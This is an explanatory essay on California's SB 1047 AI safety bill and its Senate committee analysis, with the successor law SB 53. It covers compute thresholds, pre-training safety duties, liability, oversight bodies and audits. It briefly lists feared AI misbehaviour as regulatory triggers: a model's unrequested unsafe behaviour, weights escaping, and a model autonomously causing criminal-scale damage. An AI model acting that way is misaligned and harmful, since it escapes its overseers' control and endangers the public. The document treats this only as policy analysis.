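# The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 Analysis of SB 1047: Developer Duties, Liability and Enforcement

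## The analysis, the bill and the models it covered

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, and the Senate Judiciary Committee first heard it on April 2. Supporters saw it as a precaution against AI-assisted weapons and attacks on infrastructure, while industry groups thought it was unworkable. It passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it that September.

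Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff lawyers write an analysis to advise the members. They describe current law, explain what the bill would change, quote both sides and point out where the drafting needs work. The analysis has no legal force. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), is 38 pages long and covers the bill as it stood on March 20. Its heading includes the initials CK, which match only Deputy Chief Counsel Christian Kurpiewski in the staff list on the committee's *Agenda* (2024).

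The first page is a summary. Pages 2 to 8 describe existing law and set out the bill in 19 points. They list little existing law, only two provisions on the state's Department of Technology and the Civil Code's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Comments fill most of the rest, to page 34, and cover the definition of AI, general frameworks for its responsible development, the bill's own provisions and the positions of interested groups. Lists of supporters, opponents and related bills come last. Much of the commentary is quotation. The staff's own judgments appear between the quotations, often as suggestions of what "the author may wish to" do. The author is the legislator who carries the bill, in this case Wiener.

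The staff divide the bill into six elements:

- safety and security obligations for developers of powerful AI models;
- "know your customer" obligations for operators of computing clusters, the large banks of linked machines on which such models train;
- price transparency and a ban on price discrimination, for models and clusters alike;
- enforcement and whistleblower protections;
- a Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology;
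- CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth movement. The main opponents were Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The analysis states on its first page that the bill has the support of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but the list of about forty supporters at the back includes only one union body, a district council of iron workers.

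Wiener accepted two substantive amendments at the hearing, along with some new co-authors. The first gave the bill a definition of AI that committee staff wanted the dozens of AI bills then before the Legislature to share. Staff combined language from the federal standards institute (NIST) and the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development to define AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the 2025 law that succeeded the bill uses this wording with small changes. The second amendment removed the words "in 2024" from part of the definition of a covered model, where an earlier redraft had left them by mistake.

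The vote was 8-0 when the vice-chair held the roll open for the absent chair, Thomas Umberg. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists the final count as 9-0, with two of the eleven members not voting. Roger Niello, a Republican, had told Wiener during the debate that he could not yet support the bill but would not oppose it.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026.

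### Two tests for a covered model

Almost every duty in the bill depended on the term "covered model". To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the training data. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is the model's training compute. The April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), amended after the hearing, contains two tests, and a model that met either was covered.

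A model met the compute test if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It met the performance test if it was trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Performance was to be measured using "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.

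The staff quote in full a statement in which Wiener explains the threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest models so far were believed to have used about 10^25, so the threshold was roughly ten times higher. Wiener argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is harder to forecast. Tests of existing models had found warning signs but no hazardous capability (roughly, the capacity to make mass-casualty attacks or $500 million harms significantly easier to cause). A model ten times larger might be the first to have such a capability, and nobody could rule that out without testing. On this reasoning, developers should start checking for hazardous capabilities at 10^26 operations, though a model above the threshold could still prove harmless.

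The Senate Judiciary Committee staff were a little unclear about which models the bill covered. They wrote that it focused on "frontier models" and gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as current examples, so a member could easily have concluded that the bill covered those models. By Wiener's own figures, it covered none of them. He told the committee that the bill regulated only systems "that don't even exist yet today".

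The number came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, where it determined which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Department of Commerce had discretion to adjust the federal threshold, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out, but the April bill gave nobody in California that power.

The amendment described in the footnote removed "in 2024" from the compute test, so that test applies to a model of any year. The words stayed in the performance test, where they fix the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve with the methods of 2024. As methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach that standard. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed to reach the standard after *t* years is 10^26 / *g*^*t*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025)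 estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate and prices the training at Wiener's figure of $100 million for 10^26 operations, assuming no change in the price of computing.

| Years after 2024 | Operations needed to match the 2024 standard | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |

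At this rate, the requirement drops in about fifteen months to below 10^25, the size of the largest models when the committee met. The estimate is an average and could be far off. With a threefold gain each year, the requirement would fall more slowly, to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

This is hard to reconcile with what Wiener told startups. He answered worries about innovation by saying that the duties would fall on "a very small handful" of developers whose models cost more than $100 million. That was true in 2024, but under the performance test it would probably have stopped being true within two or three years, and the staff analysis does not mention this to members. In the bill's defense, a dangerous capability is equally dangerous whether the model cost $100 million or $3 million, so a fixed performance standard makes sense if the worry is about harm. The bill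 also let a developer clear a new model by showing that it was weaker than one already found safe, which would have eased the burden on developers of cheaper, later models.

The performance test also compared real models with one that might never exist, if the bill's author was right that nobody had yet trained a model at 10^26 operations. A developer would then have had to extrapolate from smaller models to find out what the law required.

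### Objections to the threshold

The Chamber of Commerce coalition predicted that thresholds of this kind "will become obsolete within a year", forcing the Legislature to change the law again. The bill's performance test was meant to address this problem, as the staff explained, but they wrote that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity". They asked who determines which benchmarks are commonly used, which the bill did not specify. This matters because developers move on to harder tests once leading models score near the maximum, so a model from 2024 may have no score on the tests in common use two years later. Wiener promised to work on the issue.

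According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Umberg, the committee chair, raised the same weakness at the hearing, saying he had heard that FLOP would soon be an outdated metric. Wiener answered with the performance test. Umberg then went further than the staff had and asked about letting the Frontier Model Division change the metric, since legislators in 2024 could not foresee which measures would be appropriate later. Wiener had not considered this but was willing to discuss it.

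The coalition also objected that size is a poor measure of risk. It argued that a definition based on size is "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because a small malicious model can do more harm than a large responsible one. Under Wiener's account of the threshold, a large model that tested as safe would escape the heavier duties, which partly answers the objection that the definition is too broad. His account does little to answer the objection that it is too narrow, since someone could build a compact model for designing pathogens that does poorly on general benchmarks, and neither test would cover it. The staff quoted the coalition's objection but did not answer it before turning to the clarity of the definition.

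The third dispute concerned derivative models. The bill's main safety duties applied only to covered models that were not derivative. The April 8 text defines a derivative model as a modified or unmodified copy of an existing model, or an existing model combined with other software. It excludes "entirely independently trained" models. The staff's summary of the bill omits the exemption for derivative models, which appears in the analysis only in a letter from Chamber of Progress attacking it.

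Chamber of Progress argued that special treatment for the largest existing models and models built on them would entrench incumbents. At the hearing, its senior counsel, Jess Meyers, described derivative models as those already on the market and non-derivative models as the work of new entrants, and called the distinction a "regulatory moat". Meyers added that computing power was growing fast enough to bring startups over the threshold within a couple of years. Wiener replied that big technology companies, several of them members of Chamber of Progress, were the ones who kept saying the bill favored big technology companies, while many startups supported it. Umberg called the concern legitimate and asked opponents for amendment language. Wiener declined to promise any amendment to address it.

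The bill's text supports Wiener on the main point, since it gave no exemption for being first to market. If Google trained a new model from scratch above the threshold, it would have the same duties as a newcomer. Meyers had a stronger argument about incentives, because a startup that adapted another company's model would avoid duties that it would bear if it trained a large model of its own. The Chamber of Commerce coalition made the opposite complaint, that the definition covered any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) by downstream customers. For the main duties, that reading is hard to reconcile with the exemption for adapted models.

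The definition also put no ceiling on how much retraining a derivative model could receive, a gap that did not come up at the hearing. Under a literal reading, a company could have used another 10^26 operations to retrain a published model, and the result would still have been a derivative model. The final bill closed the gap. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model.

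### The threshold after April 2024

Later drafts dropped the performance test. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, until January 1, 2027, a model would instead be covered if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would set the compute figure. The bill now included Umberg's suggestion, though with a different agency, and the staff's question about benchmarks no longer applied.

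The cost test put Wiener's assurance to startups into the bill. The April text would have covered smaller and smaller models as algorithms improved, whereas the final text would have exempted larger and larger ones as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 before reaching the cost threshold. The agency could not have corrected this with its new power to adjust the compute threshold, because the $100 million condition would still have applied.

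Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave the threshold as one of his central objections. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had made a similar argument to the committee in April, and adding the cost test had made the bill more open to this criticism.

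SB 53, which Newsom signed, again sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 excluded foundation models below that threshold, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The law therefore does not cover a model below the compute threshold, however capable it is, and only the Legislature can change that threshold.

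Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has provided evidence on how well the 10^26 threshold has held up. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification by the company that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, so a narrow way of counting does not explain the low figure. A commenter in the same discussion noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to exceed the threshold.

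Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports other data from Kaplan that show how capability can grow without better pretraining. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training refines it. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The loss figures reflect compute only indirectly, and the evaluation settings varied. Still, the data weaken Wiener's 2024 premise that the size of the training run is a good guide to what the finished model can do.

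The coalition was right that the 10^26 threshold would become outdated, although a year was too pessimistic if Anthropic's models are the guide. Newsom's version of the objection has less support here. The models that fell below the threshold were general-purpose systems at or near the frontier, which the bill was written to cover, and they stayed below it through efficiency rather than specialization. The abandoned performance test would have covered them, since a model that advances the state of the art in 2026 outperforms anything 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024.

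Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called the 10^26 FLOPs threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53 and has, since June 2026, recommended lowering it to 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Outsiders cannot check this because other laboratories keep their training compute totals secret. At the sixfold annual rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about fifteen months of progress.

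## What developers had to do before training and release

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists only one liability rule as existing law, Civil Code section 1714, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Courts usually apply it after an injury, when the victim sues and a jury decides whether the defendant was careful enough. A company that trains a dangerous model pays no damages if the model injures no one.

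SB 1047's duties applied much earlier than liability under section 1714. A developer could have violated the bill by starting a training run without a written safety plan, even if the finished model never hurt anyone. The staff did not compare the two approaches, although both would have applied at once. Section 22608 of the bill preserved existing duties and remedies, so a victim could still have sued under section 1714 even if the developer had complied with the bill.

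### Hazardous capabilities

The duties depended on whether a covered model (one above the compute or performance threshold) might have a "hazardous capability". In the California Legislature's April 8 text, this meant that someone could use the model to enable any of four harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone creates or uses;
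- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage;
- damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill called these "critical harms". A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

The "significantly more difficult" test was meant to exclude help that people could easily get elsewhere, but it could exclude more than that. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered this, since its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without the robot.

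The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted to drop the $500 million floor. It argued that the figure was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing, and that developers should address a model's ability to help attack infrastructure regardless of the cost of the damage. The point about testing is persuasive. A test can show whether a model finds flaws in a power company's software, but the cost of an attack depends on which systems fail and for how long. The institute also pointed out that weapons counted only if they caused mass casualties, and it asked the bill's author to include property damage.

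The staff quoted these proposals without taking a position. At the hearing, Senator Aisha Wahab, who supported the bill, also called $500 million a very high threshold, and Wiener accepted that the number was open to debate. Every later draft kept the $500 million threshold, but the June amendments added mass casualties as an alternative to it for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. An attack that killed many people but caused less than $500 million in damage therefore no longer had to qualify under the fourth category.

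### From the training plan to yearly review

Suppose a company planned to train a new model from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations and expected it to outperform every earlier model. Before training, the company would have to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The company would have to allow a reasonable margin for safety and consider what people might do to the model after training, such as removing its safeguards or connecting it to other software.

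The April text described one way to make this finding before a model existed, though the staff analysis does not mention it. The company could compare the planned model with one that had already received a positive determination, or with a model below the threshold that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities. The new model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability, so a model designed to outperform all its predecessors could not qualify this way. If the model qualified, the company certified the finding under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

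SB 1047 would have required a developer to have safeguards in place before it started training a model covered by the bill. The developer would have had to protect the model from theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It would also have had to follow all "covered guidance", a broad category of government guidance, industry practice and technical standards.

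The analysis described the shutdown duty as covering all copies and derivative models "on all computers and storage devices". It omitted the bill's limit to devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". That limit matters to companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because they cannot shut down a stranger's copy. But the limit was badly drafted, since "a person" could be anyone, so opponents had some reason to worry about open-source models until the June amendments restricted the duty to copies the developer controlled.

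The company also needed a written safety and security protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms if it did. The protocol had to specify tests, the results that would clear the model, and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol.

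After training, the company had to test the model under this protocol and try again to make a positive determination. If it succeeded, it had to report its methods and results to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office.

If the model did not pass the tests, the company could still release it, but had to put in place reasonable safeguards against anyone using the model to cause a critical harm, impose reasonable requirements on developers who built on it, and make harms traceable to the model and its user as far as reasonably possible. The company could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

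Every year, the company then had to review its protocol and certify its compliance. The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the company's precautions would fail, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. Even developers of models with a positive determination had to reassess their safeguards periodically.

### The catch-22 argument

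The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that nobody could get past the first step. Its argument had three premises:

1. The bill required a positive safety determination before training.
2. A developer needs to test a model to make that determination.
3. A developer cannot test a model before training it.

If all three were true, the bill would have banned frontier training altogether, which the coalition called "a perpetual catch-22".

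The staff rejected the first premise. Under the bill, developers had to "determine whether" they could make the finding, and those that could not were still free to train with the safeguards in place. The staff expected most developers to be unable to make it, given the "seemingly boundless potential" of the models. They read the text correctly, and their reading defeats the argument as the coalition presented it. The second premise was also slightly too strong, because of the route for weaker models, but that route would not have helped companies building the most advanced models.

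The analysis then overstates the point by saying that the bill "does not require the cessation of development and training" when a developer cannot make the finding. Section 22603(b)(9) required a developer to refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The analysis includes this bar in its summary on page 5 but omits it from its answer to the coalition on pages 19 and 20, so a legislator who read only the discussion would have thought that safeguards were always enough.

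The bar set an easier standard than the positive determination, so it does not bring back the catch-22. A company that could not rule out that its model could help design a pathogen might still keep the risk reasonable by securing the weights and denying access to outsiders. The text allowed for such cases, since a protocol could rely on safeguards to contain a hazardous model. The coalition could fairly have argued that a developer had to judge the danger of a model that did not exist yet, and that a court might later disagree with that judgment. That would have made frontier training legally risky, though still possible.

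The Assembly committee's staff raised a different doubt about a similar clause on release. They quoted a dictionary definition of "refrain" and suggested that the clause might only require developers to try their best not to release a dangerous model. The ban on training uses the same verb. The staff's reading seems strained to me, because both clauses come under the words "shall do all of the following".

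The coalition kept making the argument. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) was still telling its members that the bill required a positive determination before training. By June, an optional "limited duty exemption" had replaced the determination, so the catch-22 argument had even less basis in the bill's text. But the Assembly committee's staff quoted CalChamber's updated version of the argument with approval, said it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists", and proposed abolishing the exemption.

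A better reason for removing the exemption was that exempting some models entirely made little sense if the bill assumed that all models above the threshold were inherently risky. CalMatters' transcript of the Assembly hearing shows that Wiener accepted the change, which would require a safety protocol and a risk assessment for every covered model.

### Vague standards and voluntary promises

The Senate staff were more sympathetic to complaints about vagueness. They acknowledged that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but worried that it appeared in "so many of the definitions and standards" that people would struggle to interpret the bill. Section 22603 of the April text uses "reasonable" and its variants 17 times and applies them to different questions. "Reasonably exclude" concerns how sure a developer is that a model lacks a capability, while "unreasonable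 risk" concerns whether the remaining danger is acceptable, so a developer could fail the first test and still pass the second.

Covered guidance included federal and state guidance, the safety practices of comparable developers, standards "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts" in universities and nonprofits, and the work of standards organizations. The coalition said nobody knew what would qualify, and wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its standards.

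According to the staff, Wiener said the bill's language was deliberately open because nobody could yet list all the right guidelines, or even the organizations that would write them, and the field would keep changing. The staff accepted this aim but still considered the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener promised to keep working on it.

Umberg, the committee chair, also called the term "a bit vague, and maybe intentionally so" at the hearing. In the CalMatters transcript, Wiener replied by talking about the compute threshold and the list of harms, and warned that too much precision would "lock ourselves in". He did not explain how a developer could tell which guidance it had to follow.

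The bigger problem was probably the word "all". Experts can disagree, and a rival's testing procedure may be secret or unsuited to another company's model. A developer that had to implement all such material, rather than just consider it, could not choose something else and explain why. Its legal duties might also change whenever another company adopted a new practice.

The staff's third drafting complaint was that the certification rules were inconsistent. A developer that made a positive determination before training had to certify it under penalty of perjury. A developer that made one after training had to report its testing within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after release, but the bill did not mention perjury for that report. The staff suggested harmonizing the two rules. The difference was odd because a company risked a criminal charge for its prediction about an unbuilt model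 but apparently not for its report on a finished one. CalChamber objected that the sworn certificate required a degree of certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain".

Chamber of Progress called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". The committee staff responded by citing voluntary commitments that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made to the White House in July 2023. The companies had agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. Most of the bill's main duties were similar to one of these commitments.

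The staff also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release. OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 after developing it, with help from outside experts who tried to make it misbehave.

This is good evidence that companies could test and secure their models, but weaker evidence that they could meet the requirements opponents found hardest. The commitments quoted in the analysis do not include ruling out dangerous capabilities before training or implementing every relevant standard. Altman described tests on a finished model, which if anything supports the coalition's point that developers learn most after training. A company can also choose how to carry out a voluntary promise, without a prosecutor judging the result.

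### What a jury would have weighed

The bill also tried to influence ordinary injury lawsuits. It told the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for cases brought by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, and to submit them to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. Jury instructions explain to jurors the law they must apply. The staff mention this task but not the five factors that the division had to consider:

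- the rigor and detail of the safety protocol that the developer actually followed;
- how that protocol compared with those of similar developers;
- the quality of its safeguards and tests for the capability involved;
- whether the developer complied with its protocol, and whether full compliance might have avoided the harm;
- how carefully the developer investigated, documented and measured the risks.

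These factors connected the bill's duties before training and release to section 1714. Suppose an attacker used a model to disable a hospital network, and an injured patient sued the model's developer. A jury instructed on these factors would have asked whether the developer tested for that kind of attack, whether rivals tested more thoroughly and whether the developer skipped steps in its own protocol. The protocol, which the developer wrote before training, would have become central evidence.

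Umberg objected that the Judicial Council, "not an agency", normally develops jury instructions. Wiener conceded at once, joking that he would never want to step on the council's toes. Under the text, the division could only propose instructions, which is a milder role than the exchange suggests. But the division would also have advised the Attorney General on violations by the same developers, which was a reason to keep it away from instructions that courts expect to be neutral.

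### The move to reasonable care

The central standard changed twice after April. The June column below shows the Assembly committee's proposed amendments, and the August column shows the Legislature's final text.

| | April | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or use safeguards | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care against unreasonable risk |
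| Express bar on risky training | Yes | No | No |
| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it | Consider it |
| Sworn certification | For findings before training | For all certifications | None |

Under the June draft, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", but the protocol still had to provide assurance that the developer would not produce an unreasonably risky model. Reasonable care, the standard in the final bill, focuses on the developer's conduct rather than the result. A developer could take reasonable care and still end up with a dangerous model, though the bill would have forbidden releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, notes that the amendments included changes recommended by Anthropic.

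The final bill also moved most of the jury factors into the statute. A court could consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed risks when deciding whether the developer had used reasonable care. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not excuse a weak protocol just by showing that other developers' protocols were equally weak.

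By August the standard read much like the ordinary care already required by section 1714. In an analysis of AB 316, a later bill on AI liability, California Legislature staff argue that the threat of negligence suits already motivates companies to take precautions. One reason for a new law is that this incentive is weakest for the harms SB 1047 targeted. A smaller developer could not pay for a disaster with mass casualties, and victims might never trace an attack to a particular model.

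The final bill would have strengthened ordinary negligence law by requiring specific precautions before training and letting the Attorney General enforce them. It would also have made developers responsible for guarding against misuse by others, whereas section 1714 leaves the courts to decide whether they are. CalChamber had argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". The bill would not have placed liability on the user alone, but it excluded harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled.

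### What SB 53 requires instead

SB 53, the 2025 law that followed the veto, has no general duty of reasonable care, unlike the final SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written shortly before the bill passed, describes a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, certain autonomous conduct or loss of control. The $1 billion damage threshold is twice the $500 million one that the Future of Life Institute had thought too high.

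The framework must explain how the developer uses recognized standards, tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate before release, and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from models the developer uses internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

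According to the committee, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. It avoids the catch-22 because no developer has to make a finding about an untrained model. It also replaces the duty to implement all covered guidance with a duty to explain how the developer incorporates standards. But a company that publishes a modest framework and follows it can comply with SB 53 even where a more careful developer would have done much more. Section 1714 still applies if someone gets hurt, and a company that ignored its published framework would probably struggle to convince a jury that it had taken ordinary care.

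## Who would detect violations: the Frontier Model Division, auditors and whistleblowers

Most of SB 1047's duties concerned work that outsiders never see, such as testing a model or following a safety protocol. To help the state learn of failures before anyone got hurt, the April text provided for reports from developers, customer records from cloud companies, voluntary outside certification and tips from employees.

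### What developers had to send

Developers would have reported to the proposed Frontier Model Division. They had to send it their certifications and safety protocols, with an updated copy within 10 business days if a protocol changed. They also had to report safety incidents. The California Legislature's April 8 text gave them 72 hours from learning of an incident, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Four kinds of event counted:

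- a covered model engaging in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested;
- theft, release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a hazardous capability.

The second category left out models with a positive safety determination, so the state might not have heard about the theft of such a model. If the determination was right, the thief would have gained little that was dangerous, but the state would have had good reason to check the determination.

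The Frontier Model Division would have published summaries of the certifications and anonymized incident reports, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have hosted confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices, and appointed a committee to advise the Governor on AI emergencies. Its strongest power would have been writing safety guidance, because developers would have had to implement all "covered guidance", including the division's own.

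The division had much less power to investigate. It could ask for extra information in the annual certifications, but the bill gave it no authority to inspect a company or test a model. If a developer filed a misleading certification, the division would have had little to compare it with except the developer's own incident reports.

Fees, including a charge for each certification, would have funded the Frontier Model Division, up to the reasonable cost of running it. The staff analysis lists nine of the division's duties but omits the fees, information that would have helped members judge whether California could afford the division. If it had cost $10 million a year and five developers had split the bill equally, each would have paid $2 million, a small sum next to a $100 million training run. Fees would not have covered startup costs, though, because the division needed staff before the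 first certifications arrived. The Legislature would also have had to appropriate the fees before the division could spend them.

### Cloud customer records

A developer might also have sent the state nothing at all. The bill's answer was to make operators of large computing clusters keep records on their customers. A cluster counted if its machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching the threshold for a covered model would take

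10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the theoretical speed, the run would take 29 days. A cluster half as large could do the same work in twice the time, but its operator would have had no duties.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and internet addresses, check the information every year, and keep the records for seven years. It also needed a way to shut the cluster down in an emergency. The operator had to send the records only if the division or the Attorney General requested them, so they would mainly have helped an investigator who already suspected a violation. They would not have helped with a company that trained models in its own data center,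 since it had no cloud provider.

The bill's performance test would also have lowered the trigger over time. At the sixfold yearly gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, a cluster of the minimum size could train a covered model in about two days after one year and eight hours after two. Operators would have had to collect payment details and internet addresses for increasingly ordinary rentals.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described these rules without criticizing them. They also repeated an apparent drafting slip that required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the duty applied to customers with enough computing power to train one. The Assembly changed the word to "train" in June.

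### Who checks the companies' reports

On oversight, the staff mainly proposed checking what developers reported. They suggested that Wiener strengthen the division and the Attorney General, perhaps by "authorizing or mandating" audits by the government or accredited outsiders. The April text already required developers to audit their own compliance, but required them to use third parties only "as appropriate". The division would accredit outside certifiers for three years at a time, but developers would not have to hire one.

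The Future of Life Institute argued in its letter that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed either letting the division audit developers or requiring audits by third parties that the division had certified. The staff quoted the letter at length and agreed that independent audits, along with more resources for the division, "may be critical".

The case for outside checks is strong because a developer has money at stake when it decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. But government and private audits both depend on a capable state office. Government audits need experts within the government. Private audits shift most of the work to outside firms, but a company that picks and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one. Accreditation can keep lenient auditors out only if the accrediting office can recognize a bad audit.

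Senator Dave Min doubted that California could build an office like the Frontier Model Division. According to the CalMatters transcript, he compared AI with banking, where he had worked, and said that states pay regulators less than the federal government does and are often seen as less competent. He cited California's handling of the Silicon Valley Bank collapse. With a weak regulator, companies might treat the state's framework as a box to check, and lobbyists could then tell Congress that a strong state law made federal rules unnecessary. Min voted for the bill but asked Wiener to consider limiting it to what the state could do well.

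Wiener replied that no government regulates perfectly and that this bill required less of the state than banking law does. The bill required no license or government approval before training or release. It set rules for responsible testing, and the Attorney General could sue companies that broke them.

That was accurate about licensing but understated the division's job. The division would have had to write guidance "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models more powerful than any that existed. That would have required the kind of experts Min thought the state would struggle to hire. Senator Aisha Wahab agreed that governments cannot compete with private companies for talent, but she saw this as a reason to start investing.

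Umberg, the committee chair, did not believe that the state's budget and technology would allow it to have every part of the bill working by January 1, 2025. He called a phase-in "critical". Wiener agreed to delay some parts as long as the safety evaluations took effect quickly. This was probably the right priority, but it could have left developers sending reports to an office that was not ready to read them.

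### The case for leaving it to Washington

The industry coalition thought that California should not be doing this work. It pointed out in its letter that President Biden's executive order already made developers of the riskiest models notify the federal government and share their safety test results. Federal agencies were also writing testing guidelines. The coalition argued that a separate California system would confuse developers about which standards applied and add costs "without commensurate gains in safety". Roger Niello, the Republican who had withheld his support, added that California could not prevent the harms if other states and countries did nothing.

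Wiener answered that Congress had failed to pass laws on social media or data privacy despite support from both parties. Lobbyists had also told him to wait for Congress in 2018, when he wrote California's net neutrality law, and six years later Congress had still not acted. If Congress ever passed a good AI law, it could override California's. He told Niello that a treaty would be ideal, but that California was a sensible place to start because so much AI development happens there.

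Wiener had the better argument about reporting. He warned the committee that the executive order's future was in doubt. If California had relied on that order, as the coalition suggested, the reports would have lost their legal basis when Trump revoked it less than a year later. The coalition's concern about conflicting standards was more reasonable, because the bill would have required developers to implement all covered guidance.

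### From a division to a board

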